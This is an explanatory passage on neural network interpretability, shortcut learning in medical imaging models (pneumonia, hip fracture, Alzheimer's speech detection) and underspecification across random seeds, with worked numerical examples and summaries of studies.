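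That result turned out to depend heavily on the examples. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, report that one popular set of embeddings, GloVe, solved 75% of such analogies in an early test and under 30% in a larger one. The survey also collects features with other shapes:

- GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as a circle. A single direction can put the days in order, but it would place Sunday as far as possible from Monday.
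- Three language models represent the numbers in two-digit addition as a spiral.
- A small recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one item at a time, stores the position of an item in nested shells, like the layers of an onion.

These examples refute the strong claim that all features are directions, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. The weak claim, that some features are directions, is hard to refute because a supporter can always reply that a counterexample wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose that a claim should name the model, the layer, the feature and the data. A feature y is linear at that layer if, for some weights W and constant b, W·h + b estimates y over those data with an average error below a stated tolerance.

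How researchers define a feature can determine whether they find it in a network's activations. In one experiment, researchers used weighted sums of activations to read the state of the board from a small transformer that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. They were right only 62% to 75% of the time when predicting whether a square held a black or a white disc, but 99% of the time when predicting whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network represented the board linearly, but relative to the player about to move, which the researchers had not thought of at first.

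Whether a model represents a relation linearly may also depend on how often the related things appear together in the training data. One study found linear representations for relations that come up often, such as a country and its capital, and none for rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive. The mathematical arguments for linear features apply to a model's last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest ones in the middle layers, a mismatch that remains unexplained.

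Barez and colleagues conclude that linearity is a useful approximation that holds in some settings but not all. The evidence supports this, so an auditor who searches only for directions can miss a feature stored in another shape. Finding a direction also doesn't show that the model uses the feature to produce its output. Lee and colleagues treat that as a separate question from whether the feature is readable from the activations. Answering it requires changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes accordingly.

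### Size, interaction and missing words

Even without superposition, a large network would be hard to read. The pentagon has ten weights and five constants, while a large language model can have a hundred billion weights. Reading them all at one per second, without a break, would take about 3,200 years.

The weights also don't act separately. If every layer were linear, three layers with weights W₁, W₂ and W₃ would amount to a single table, W₃W₂W₁, and each input would have a fixed effect on each output. The ReLU prevents this. In the pentagon, activating C raises the reading of B from zero to 0.309 when A is present but doesn't change it when A is absent, so C has no fixed effect on B. In a deep network, thousands of such conditions feed into those of the next layer.

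Tracing a path through the layers is therefore possible but rarely conclusive. A researcher might find a part of a model that retrieves facts about Paris and show by experiment that it matters. But Barez and colleagues note that other, unidentified parts may contribute to the same behavior, so it is hard to tell whether the known part is the whole explanation. Most current methods also explain a single token, while a chatbot's answer may run to hundreds, each depending on those before it.

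Some features may have no name. Zeiler and Fergus did not expect to find a "grass" map in a network's fifth layer, but grass is a familiar concept. Elhage and colleagues do not require a feature to be something people can understand. For example, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has described. Barez and colleagues also allow for concepts that are stable and useful inside a network but have no natural description in human language, and they say that researchers have hardly explored how to identify them. A search that scores features by how easily people can label them will tend to miss features like these.

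### Which properties make a network opaque

In 2024, Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, tried to identify the cause of opacity. He distinguishes two kinds. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, its parameters resulted from its training data. He then considers five properties that almost all deep networks have and asks which of them is enough by itself to produce either kind of opacity.

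For his test, he starts with a model that everyone finds easy to read and adds one property at a time. He uses small decision trees, which are nested if-then rules, and small Naive Bayes classifiers, which weigh separate pieces of evidence by their probabilities.

| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many parameters | Yes | No |
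| Continuity | Graded values instead of discrete symbols | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Outputs not proportional to inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Internal quantities with no defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Training on small batches in a certain order | No | Yes, unless the order is sure not to affect the result |

Most of the "no" answers come from counterexamples. Small decision trees are nonlinear and small Naive Bayes classifiers are continuous, yet people can read both. Søgaard argues that instrumentality doesn't explain opacity either, though it sounds more serious because a hidden neuron stands for nothing in particular. Scientists routinely use compound quantities, Søgaard notes. Mass, for example, is the product of volume and density, and a small tree with a rule about mass is still easy to follow.

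A network's size makes it hard to read. A reader can understand that eight positive words in a film review outweighed four negative ones, but cannot make sense of a million small weights outweighing another million. The Fisher vector classifier in the previous section supports this argument, because it is opaque even though its formulas are written out and its last step is linear.

A model's size does not make its training hard to understand, however. Each parameter of a Naive Bayes classifier is a simple statistic of the training data, so a person could compute any one of them no matter how many the model has. The weights of a neural network are not simple statistics of this kind, even if there are only two, because their final values depend on the order in which the training program presented thousands of examples. How the weights were produced does not affect inference-opacity. In principle,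 randomly drawn starting weights could match those of a trained network exactly, and the untrained network would be just as hard to read.

Søgaard also suggests that no small model is inference-opaque. This is plausible, but partly because he attributes to size the difficulty of following a long chain of ReLUs or understanding a hidden quantity that combines too many inputs. Superposition would also count as an effect of size. This account doesn't explain why one network can be easier to read than another with the same number of parameters, which is what researchers who build models to be readable need to know.

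His account does explain why simplifying a network only helps up to a point. Some methods can remove 95% of a network's parameters with little loss of accuracy, but a network that started with a million would still have 50,000. A summary short enough for a person to grasp has to leave out more, which is likely to make it less faithful to the network.

### What a person can know about a program

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, asks what people would need to know about a program for it to count as transparent. She sets aside secrecy and lack of expertise, and describes three kinds of knowledge that a skilled person might have or lack:

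- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, that is, the general rules by which it turns inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

Understanding one of these does not guarantee understanding the others. For instance, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of telescopes on high-altitude balloons. Someone who understood the algorithm and the code perfectly could still miss the resulting errors, which arise only during the run. A complete record of one run, in turn, may reveal very little about the general rule.

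A neural network is often in this last position. Creel writes that someone with the weights and an image could trace the response of every neuron and predict the classification. At least for smaller networks, then, people can know how the program works step by step, but they still wouldn't know why it classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed. They lack functional transparency, which means they don't know the algorithm that the network learned, even though engineers wrote the learning algorithm.

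### The case against calling it a black box

Some people object to the phrase "black box" because no step of a network's calculation is hidden. Its weights are numbers in a file, and anyone who has the file can inspect them all and recompute any output. These critics also say that companies should have to show that the systems they deploy are fit for use.

Søgaard partly agrees. He describes what happens inside a network as too complex, not inaccessible, and thinks human experts are more opaque. He imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnea have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. She diagnoses the condition in a new patient who also has them. Mary may not know whether the eyebrows influenced her, and nobody can replay her reasoning. If a network made the diagnosis from a photograph, an auditor could edit the eyebrows and run the network again to see whether the diagnosis changed.

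Access to the weights is a real advantage because it lets an auditor confirm that a recorded output came from a given model, repeat a decision as often as necessary, and change one input or one neuron to measure the effect. The objection also refutes the idea that a network contains something no examination could reach.

But recomputing an output shows only what the network does with one input, and an auditor usually wants to know about inputs that nobody has tried. Checking individual inputs is almost enough for the pentagon, because its five features can be on or off in only 32 combinations, and a person could check them all. LeNet-5, the digit reader from 1998, takes images of 1,024 pixels. With 256 levels of brightness per pixel, there are about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible images. To say anything general about them, an auditor needs a description of the rule the network follows, and the weights do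 not include one.

Similarly, anyone with the horse classifier's weights could have recomputed every score without learning that the classifier relied on a copyright tag.

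## How networks learn shortcuts that pass the test and fail elsewhere

The classifier that relied on copyright tags did well on its held-out test because the test pictures had the tags too. A model that relies on such a shortcut can fail badly elsewhere, as a hypothetical example with two hospitals shows.

### A model that reads only the hospital

Suppose researchers want a network to detect a lung disease. They collect 1,000 chest scans, half from ill patients and half from healthy ones. Hospital A scanned 90% of the ill patients, and hospital B scanned 90% of the healthy ones.

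| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 450 | 50 |
| Hospital B | 50 | 450 |

The hospitals use different scanners, which leave slightly different traces in the image. A model that uses only those traces, labeling every scan from A "ill" and every scan from B "healthy", labels 900 of the 1,000 patients correctly. Scans set aside at random have roughly the same proportions, so the model also scores about 90% on the held-out test. A model that uses the appearance of the lungs, and is correct for 85% of both ill and healthy patients at any hospital, scores lower on this test.

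Hospital A then installs the higher-scoring model, which uses the shortcut, and runs it on everyone who comes in for a scan. Only 10% of these people are ill, a much lower share than in the researchers' data, because the researchers had taken A's scans mostly from ill patients. The model labels everyone ill and is right 10% of the time, while the model that doesn't use the shortcut would still have been right 85% of the time. At hospital B, the installed model would label everyone healthy. If 10% of B's patients are also ill, it would miss all of them and still score 90%, the same as on the held-out test.

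A real network could use both cues. If the cues are independent of each other among ill patients, and also among healthy ones, the lowest average loss is 0.42 for a model that uses only the lungs, 0.33 for one that uses only the hospital, and 0.22 for one that uses both, so training favors using both. But the combined model, though it has learned a real sign of disease, gives every patient the same label as the hospital-only model. A sign of disease in the lungs multiplies the odds of illness by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and its absence divides them by the same amount. The hospital multiplies or divides the odds by 9, so it determines the label when the two cues conflict. For example, a patient at A with clear lungs gets a 61% probability of illness and is labeled "ill".

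### Why the easy cue wins

In that example the shortcut was more accurate than the intended cue, but networks also learn shortcuts when both cues are equally accurate. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with small pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. A simple three-layer network trained on them did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers put the shapes in other places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to sort them by position.

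They sort the rules a network could learn by how far each one works:

- Some rules fail even on the training pictures. An example is "star if there is any white pixel", since both shapes are white.
- Overfitting rules work on the training pictures but not on a held-out test.
- Shortcuts work on the held-out test as well, but fail on data that differ systematically from it.
- The intended rule, here to go by shape, works on all of these.

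Counting white pixels would also have passed the held-out test, because the moons were smaller than the stars. A test that keeps the original arrangement of positions and sizes can't show whether a network uses shape, position or pixel count. Pictures with random positions would reveal whether it relies on position, and pictures with random sizes would reveal whether it counts pixels, but testers have to think of making them.

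The network learned position rather than shape because position was easier to learn. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a network's design, its training data, the loss and the method of adjusting the weights together determine which rules are easy to learn. In this network, every unit in the first layer had a separate weight for each pixel, so a single unit could detect white pixels in one corner. Recognizing a star wherever it appears is much harder for such a network. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have learned this shortcut.

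Once a network has learned a good cue, learning another can reduce its loss only a little further. With the usual loss, each example pushes the network's score up or down by an amount proportional to p − y, where p is the predicted probability of illness and y is 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one. At the start of training p is about 0.5, so an ill patient at hospital A produces a push of 0.5. Once the network has learned to tell the hospitals apart and p has reached 0.9, the push is only 0.1. The strong pushes now come from the 100 patients whose hospital suggests the wrong diagnosis. The network could learn about lungs from these patients, but a large network can also memorize them one by one. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, gives this as a reason why networks with very many weights can be especially prone to shortcuts.

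Training does not favor the intended cue when another cue lowers the loss as fast or faster. This is a safer claim than the conclusion by Geirhos and colleagues that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution", which is either too strong or circular. Unless someone can say in advance which solution is easiest, whatever the network learned will count as the easy one. Their survey also cites experiments in which networks learned a shortcut that was not inherently easier than the relevant cue, and others in which they learned the shortcut because the relevant cue was noisier.

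### Rats and students

Geirhos and colleagues argue that animals and people do the same thing. In one experiment, rats seemed to find their way through a maze by small differences in the color of its walls, which was surprising because rats have very poor color vision. It turned out that they were smelling the paint. When the experimenters controlled for smell, the ability disappeared. (This is an anecdote that a colleague told one of the researchers in the 1990s and later confirmed by email, so it illustrates the idea better than it supports it.)

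Their other example is a student who memorizes a history book and does well on a multiple-choice exam, perhaps better than a classmate who tried to understand the subject. Research on education supports this one, finding that memorizing helps on typical multiple-choice tests but tends to fail on essay questions. As long as the grades are good, the student has little reason to study differently.

In both cases, people make an inference without noticing it. A person would need color vision to solve the maze, so people assume that a rat that solves it has color vision. People recognize a cow by its shape, so they assume that a network that scores well on cows does too. The network may instead be detecting grass, and then fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues suggest not crediting a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its score equally well.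 This is a sensible default for an auditor, but the shortcut is only a hypothesis until somebody tests whether the network uses it.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

The best-known medical case closely resembles the two-hospital example. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as pneumonia, against 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Many Mount Sinai patients were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the team also counted cases there in which a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

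The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on held-out images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The drop in Indiana exposed the problem, and the held-out results contained another clue. The same network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, both well below its score on the two together. The pooled test contains many pairs of an ill patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH, and knowing the hospital is enough to rank those correctly. After an outside review, the team added a baseline that ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, and it reached an AUC of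 0.861.

The team trained a separate network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. Metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right were a strong cue, but covering them would not have solved the problem. The team divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, and in an average image, any one of 36 regions was enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

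The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers chose the pneumonia rates themselves. They trained a network on each of five groups of 20,000 patients. In every group, half the patients came from each hospital system, and the overall pneumonia rate was 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | AUC on held-out images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
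| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Of the five networks, the one with the worst held-out score did best in Indiana. Choosing the network with the best held-out score would have meant picking the one that did worst there. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so each of its scores could be off by almost 0.1, but the gap between the held-out and Indiana scores was significant in all four unbalanced groups and absent in the balanced one.

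The pneumonia network had probably learned both signs of pneumonia and signs of the hospital, like the combined model in the two-hospital example, though its held-out score doesn't show how much each contributed. Knowing the hospital doesn't help rank patients within Mount Sinai, where the network still reached 0.805. In Indiana it did at least as well as the networks trained on one hospital system, which reached 0.725 and 0.756. These results don't support the stronger claims often made about the study. Geirhos and colleagues write that the network predicted reasonably well without learning much about pneumonia, and *Shortcuts*, an essay in The Gradient by three of the same researchers, adds that it only looked at the tokens. The study's evidence about tokens came from a different network, which was trained to identify hospitals.

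Data from a single hospital can also contain shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable scans taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41% on the wards and 33% in the emergency department, so a network could use the department as a clue when predicting pneumonia.

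### Hip fractures and the scanner

Some of the same researchers then looked for shortcuts within one health system, Mount Sinai. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech et al., 2019) used 23,557 hip radiographs, about 3% of which showed a fracture. Their model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. They could also use the same images to identify the scanner model almost perfectly and to predict, with an AUC of 0.79, whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

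A doctor who suspects a fracture may send the patient to a different department or ask for a faster scan, so a model can use the department and the urgency of the request to predict fractures without examining the bone. To measure how much the model depended on these details, the researchers changed the test set by pairing each image that showed a fracture with one that didn't, from a patient who was as similar as possible in certain respects.

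| How the researchers chose the images without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar scanner, department, order priority and so on | 0.52 |

Once everything matched, the model was guessing. Matching by age and sex, which is what an auditor might try first, had revealed almost nothing.

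The result is weaker evidence about deep learning in general than it may seem. The researchers used a network trained on everyday photographs, rather than training the whole network on hip images. They reduced its output to ten numbers that captured most of the variation between images, and fitted a simple classifier to those. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers. A model built this way could hardly avoid depending on the scanner, and may have had little information about fractures.

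The researchers also ran the matching test on a fracture detector that Gale and colleagues had built in Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 on both random and matched patients. Gale's team had first trained a network to find the hip joint and crop the image around it, and had kept more detail, at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels instead of 299 by 299. They also had twice as many training images, a higher share of fractures and more careful labels. The Australian data had fewer variables to match by, so the test was weaker. Still, not every network trained on data that contains a shortcut depends on it.

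### Skin markings, COVID-19 and silence

Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mole. Winkler and colleagues reported in 2019 that these markings affected a network for telling melanomas from harmless moles. According to *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, a later paper on a similar task, the network rated several harmless moles as more dangerous when they had markings next to them, and it correctly cleared significantly fewer of them. Comparing marked and unmarked moles exposed the shortcut. Some of the later paper's own photographs also had markings, but all of its photographs showed melanomas, so a network could not have used markings to tell harmless growths from dangerous ones. It could still have used them to tell thick melanomas from thin ones if doctors marked the worst-looking growths more often.

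During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers quickly assembled collections of chest X-rays, often taking images of infected patients from one source and images of other patients from another. This is the two-hospital example with 100% in place of 90%, so a network can get a perfect score by recognizing the source. DeGrave and colleagues showed in 2021 that networks trained on such data seemed accurate but failed on images from new hospitals.

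Networks can also learn shortcuts from sound. The Pitt corpus is the largest public collection of recordings for detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech, and hundreds of papers cite it. In the recordings, people with and without the disease describe a picture of a kitchen scene. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) adapted wav2vec 2.0, a large network already trained on a lot of speech, and classified 97.2% of the recordings correctly. They were suspicious because similar methods scored only about 80% on other collections.

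Researchers cut all the speech out of the recordings and trained a network on the silences, and it identified the participants' diagnoses with 98.9% accuracy. A network trained on the participants' voices also identified their diagnoses 83.1% of the time when tested on the interviewer's voice. The recordings of the two groups apparently had different background noise. After the researchers removed steady noise and evened out the volume, accuracy fell to 63.1% on the silences and to 82% on the full recordings, about the same as elsewhere.

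An auditor can check for shortcuts by deleting the part of the input that should matter and seeing whether a model can still find the answer. If it can, the data contains a shortcut. If it can't, that is weaker evidence that the data has no shortcut, since one may be in the part the auditor deleted. The check takes little work and requires neither a second hospital nor access to the network's weights.

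### Whether more data helps

More data from the same sources does not remove a shortcut. With a million scans instead of 1,000, hospital A would still have 90% of the ill patients, and a network would only learn to link the hospital with illness more reliably. Geirhos and colleagues write that large real-world datasets usually still contain systematic biases, and that carelessly collecting material from the web can introduce new ones.

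Broader data can help, but only if it weakens the link between the shortcut and the label. Pooling the Mount Sinai and NIH collections broadened the pneumonia data but created a shortcut that neither had alone. When Zech and colleagues gave both collections the same pneumonia rate, the advantage on the held-out test disappeared.

Training a network first on a large and varied dataset has a mixed record of preventing shortcuts. It probably helped the deep network that recognized horses without the copyright tag. But the pneumonia network was first trained on ImageNet, and wav2vec 2.0 on large amounts of speech, and both still learned the shortcut in the new data. BERT, a language model from 2018, was trained on a great deal of text before researchers trained it to choose between arguments. It relied on cue words such as "not", and its accuracy fell to chance when they removed the cues.

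These networks are all small compared with the models of 2026, so we can't infer from them how often the newest models take shortcuts. But a large model that has never trained on the 1,000 scans cannot have learned that hospital A means illness, which gives it an advantage over a network built for the task. It may lose that advantage as soon as someone trains it further on those scans. It may also have learned other shortcuts from its original data, where nobody has listed which features predict which outcomes.

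### Retraining and reweighting

If researchers know about the shortcut, they can try to break the link between hospital and illness. In the two-hospital example, they could count each of the 50 healthy patients at A and the 50 ill patients at B nine times. Ill patients then carry half the weight at each hospital, so a model that uses only the hospital scores 50% by this count, while a model that uses signs of illness in the scan still scores 85%. But someone has to know that the hospital matters and record it for each scan. And once a large network has memorized the 100 rare patients, their loss is close to zero, so multiplying it by nine has little effect.

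Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five correction methods under conditions they consider realistic for medicine, with little data and a very strong shortcut. One task, almost a real version of the two-hospital example, was to find breast cancer in microscope images from two hospitals whose images differ in color. In one version, 98% of the cancer images came from one hospital and 98% of the healthy ones from the other. The uncorrected network scored 99% on validation images with the same proportions. It scored 55.3% on a test set with equal numbers from all four groups (cancer or healthy, from either hospital), and only 9.2% on the worst group.

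They then tried to repair the network in five ways:

- Deep feature reweighting leaves most of the network alone and retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from each group.
- Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) retrains the whole network and gives more weight to whichever groups have the highest loss.
- P-ClArC looks for the direction in a layer's activations that represents the shortcut. If v is that direction, with length 1, it replaces the activations h by h − (v·h)v + (v·z)v, where z is the average for images without the shortcut. Every image then has the same value along v.
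- RR-ClArC finds the same direction, but retrains the network with a penalty that grows with the effect of a small step along v on the output.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation alters an image until the network changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the right answer has really changed. Suppose it makes an ill patient's scan from A look like one from B and the network now answers "healthy". The teacher sees that the lungs are still diseased, and the altered scan joins the training data with the label "ill".

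Delzer and Bender used five image collections, four of them in two versions, which gives nine tests. These are the averages over the nine, when the methods that need to know each image's group had the correct information:

| Method | Average accuracy over the groups | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
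| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 84.1% | 63.4% |

All five helped on average, but even the best left a group in which, on average, more than a third of the answers were wrong. It also failed in one version of the cancer task, where accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2% while average accuracy stayed at 75.4%.

The winner had an advantage that the table doesn't show. Its teacher was a second network trained on data without the shortcut, and a hospital with this problem would not have such data. A human expert could replace the teacher, but the method made four altered versions of every image, so the expert would have to judge about 4,000 images for every 1,000 originals. Bender is also one of the method's inventors. Deep feature reweighting probably did worse than it could have, because it had to reuse images that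 the network had already memorized, while its inventors recommend using new ones. Earlier studies found that deep feature reweighting and Group DRO work well when the rare groups have hundreds of images, but here those groups usually had eight.

The other methods needed labels showing which images contained the shortcut. When Delzer and Bender tried to produce these labels with spectral relevance analysis, the heatmap-sorting method from the horse study, they got usable results in only five of the nine cases, mostly by picking out the clusters by eye. The corrections usually worked less well with those labels.

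Choosing the best version of a corrected network was also hard. The validation data usually had two images from each rare group, so the measured accuracy for such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. In a few cases a method did better with partly wrong group labels than with correct ones, which suggests that luck played a large part. A team with only biased data may therefore have no reliable way to tell whether a correction worked.

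### A flaw in the model or in the task

Whether learning a shortcut counts as a failure depends on what the network's builders asked for. In the two-hospital example, they asked for labels that match 1,000 scans as closely as possible. No rule using those two cues does better than 90%, so the shortcut was a correct solution to the task they set. The Gradient essay takes roughly this view of the stars and moons example. Position and shape both solve the training task, so we have no reason to expect a network to choose the one people have in mind. The essay attributes the problem to the difference between what people think a task is and what it actually rewards.

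The survey also argues that whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the goal. Its example is a network that uses the background to sort photographs into land birds and water birds. The background is a shortcut if the goal is to identify the bird. But the same pictures and labels could be used to train a network to classify habitats, and then the background would be the right cue and the bird's features would be the shortcut.

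The model's design also affects which rule it learns. A convolutional network trained on the same stars and moons would have had to learn a different rule, and cropping to the hip joint may have helped Gale's team avoid the scanner shortcut. Engineers can choose a design that makes the intended rule easier to learn, but only if they know what that rule is.

Whether a cue is acceptable can also depend on the intended use. Badgeley and colleagues think that a fully automatic screening system may as well use the scanner or the patient's age if they improve its predictions. But a radiologist who already knows that the patient is old and has had a fall needs to learn from the model what the bones show. A radiologist who adjusts for age when the model's score already reflects it counts the same evidence twice. In their simulation, this double counting lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.84.

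Sometimes the labels are the problem. Amazon's hiring program reproduced past hiring decisions well, but those decisions were the wrong labels for its purpose. Removing the applicants' names would not have helped, because the program could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. According to The Gradient's essay, a high score also cannot show that a task makes sense. For example, a network might appear to predict creditworthiness from skin color by using whatever happened to correlate with the labels.

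Testing on data from other hospitals, the usual remedy, will not expose every mistake of this kind. Zech and colleagues warn about networks that detect a collapsed lung. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many images labeled with the condition also show a tube, which is much easier to see than the collapse. Doctors everywhere use these tubes, so a network that relies on them could pass a test at every hospital. It would miss patients who have just arrived in the emergency department and have no tube yet.

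## Why models with the same test score can behave differently

A training program draws a network's starting weights at random and shuffles the examples, and a number called the random seed determines both. A second run with another seed produces a network with different weights but usually almost the same score on the held-out test. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) argue that engineers' common practice of treating such networks as interchangeable is a mistake, and a key reason why models that passed their tests behave badly in use.

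### Many models, one score

The risk of a model f on a source of data P is its average loss on examples from that source:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

Here ℓ is the loss on one example, x is the input and y is the right answer. A held-out test estimates this kind of average. A network's design allows one model for each setting of the weights, and F* is the set of those models whose risk is within some small amount ε of the lowest possible. Successful training returns one member of F*, but the loss does not determine which one. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that have equally good held-out scores but behave differently elsewhere.

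A simple example is a model with two inputs and two weights, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the right answer is always x₁. If x₂ equals x₁ throughout the training data, then f = (w₁ + w₂)x₁, and any two weights that add up to 1 give perfect answers. The held-out examples come from the same source, so all of these models get a perfect score on them too.

In use, x₂ becomes −x₁, so the output is now (w₁ − w₂)x₁. A model with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 is still right. A model with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 outputs −x₁, which is wrong unless x₁ is zero.

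The starting weights determine which model training returns. With the squared error (f − x₁)² as the loss, the derivative is 2(f − x₁)x₁ for the first weight and 2(f − x₁)x₂ for the second. These are equal when x₁ = x₂, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount and the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value. The model's output in use depends only on that difference. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3) and outputs 0.4x₁ in use, which at least has the right sign. A run that starts at (−0.1, 0.3) ends at (0.3, 0.7) and gets the sign wrong on every input. If the program draws both starting weights from the same distribution, half of all runs end up like the second one, and more training examples with x₁ = x₂ would not help.

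### Failures that the data force

The two-hospital example in the previous section shows a different kind of failure. There the hospital was the more accurate cue, so every model whose loss was close to the lowest relied heavily on it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, because the training task conflicts with what people want from the model.

The two kinds need different remedies. Making a model ignore the hospital requires changing the data, the labels or the loss, and accepting a lower score on the original test. In the example with two weights, the right model already has a perfect score, so choosing it wouldn't lower the score, but the test can't be used to identify it. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) makes the general point that, without further assumptions, nobody can determine from performance on the training distribution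 which model will do best on a different one.

An auditor can find a structural failure by examining any one of the good models a training procedure produces, because they all have it. An underspecified failure may be absent from the model the auditor examines and present in the next one.

### Networks that differ only in their seed

To test whether models with the same test score behave differently in practice, D'Amour's team trained groups of models that differed only in the random seed. They then compared how much the models' performance varied on ordinary held-out data and on harder tests. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes the main results.

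For photographs, the team trained 50 networks of a standard design, ResNet-50, on ImageNet. Their scores on the usual validation pictures were practically the same. The team then tested them on ImageNet-C, which contains the same kind of pictures with blur, coarse pixels, or altered contrast or brightness. On some of these corruptions, accuracy varied between the networks by orders of magnitude more than on clean pictures. A network's accuracy on one corruption also poorly predicted its accuracy on another. Larger models first trained on 300 million pictures showed a similar pattern when the seed varied only in the last stage of training.

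*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) later measured this variation in 1,000 smaller networks trained on ImageNet. It estimated how much their true accuracy varied after subtracting the noise from using a finite test set. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on the main validation source and 0.257 on a collection of sketches. With that much variation on sketches, the best and worst of 50 networks would differ by more than a percentage point on average. The difference is real but too small to separate good networks from bad ones, and retraining with a new seed is unlikely to fix a model that does badly on sketches.

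The medical results are closer to what an auditor would worry about. Researchers tested models that detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs on a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance varied more with the seed on that camera than the ordinary test suggested it would. For another group of models, which recognized skin conditions, overall accuracy was stable from seed to seed, but accuracy for patients with particular skin types was not. Trained laypeople had estimated the skin types from old photographs, so some of the group labels may be wrong. Developers had validated both research systems only on randomly held-out data, and the medical field already expects more than that before a product reaches patients.

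The team also built language models on top of BERT, and the seed could change how much a model relied on correlations between gender and occupation. Models that predicted acute kidney injury from health records differed in how much they relied on the patient's physiology and how much on signs of how the hospital operated. They differed in the same way as w₁ and w₂, and the difference becomes visible when the hospital changes its routines.

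### Three kinds of stress test

A stress test checks one required behavior that an average score leaves open. D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds.

A stratified test divides the test data by some attribute and gives a separate score for each group, as with the skin types. Suppose a group makes up 5% of patients. One model is right for 90% of patients both inside and outside the group. Another is right for 71% of the group and 91% of other patients. Both have an overall accuracy of 90%. A stratified test requires no new images, but somebody has to record the attribute, and the group has to be big enough to measure.

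A shifted test uses data from changed conditions, such as the new camera, the corrupted photographs, or the Indiana radiographs in the pneumonia study. Testers must guess which conditions the model will encounter, and artificial blur may be a poor substitute for the effect of a dirty lens.

A contrastive test changes one thing in an input and compares the two outputs. For example, a tester can swap "he" for "she" in a sentence about a doctor and see whether the model's answer changes when it shouldn't. Pasting a copyright tag into a picture of a car was also a contrastive test. The change must either leave the correct answer the same or alter it in a known way. Such a change is easy to make by swapping a pronoun, but hard to make in an X-ray.

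Stratified, shifted and contrastive tests are not substitutes for one another. In the example with two weights, a stratified test would find no difference between the perfect models, because they all agree on every input where x₁ = x₂, however the tester groups those inputs. A shifted test with x₂ = −x₁ would separate them. So would a contrastive test that keeps x₁ fixed and raises x₂ by 1, because the output then rises by w₂.

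### How much of the difference is luck

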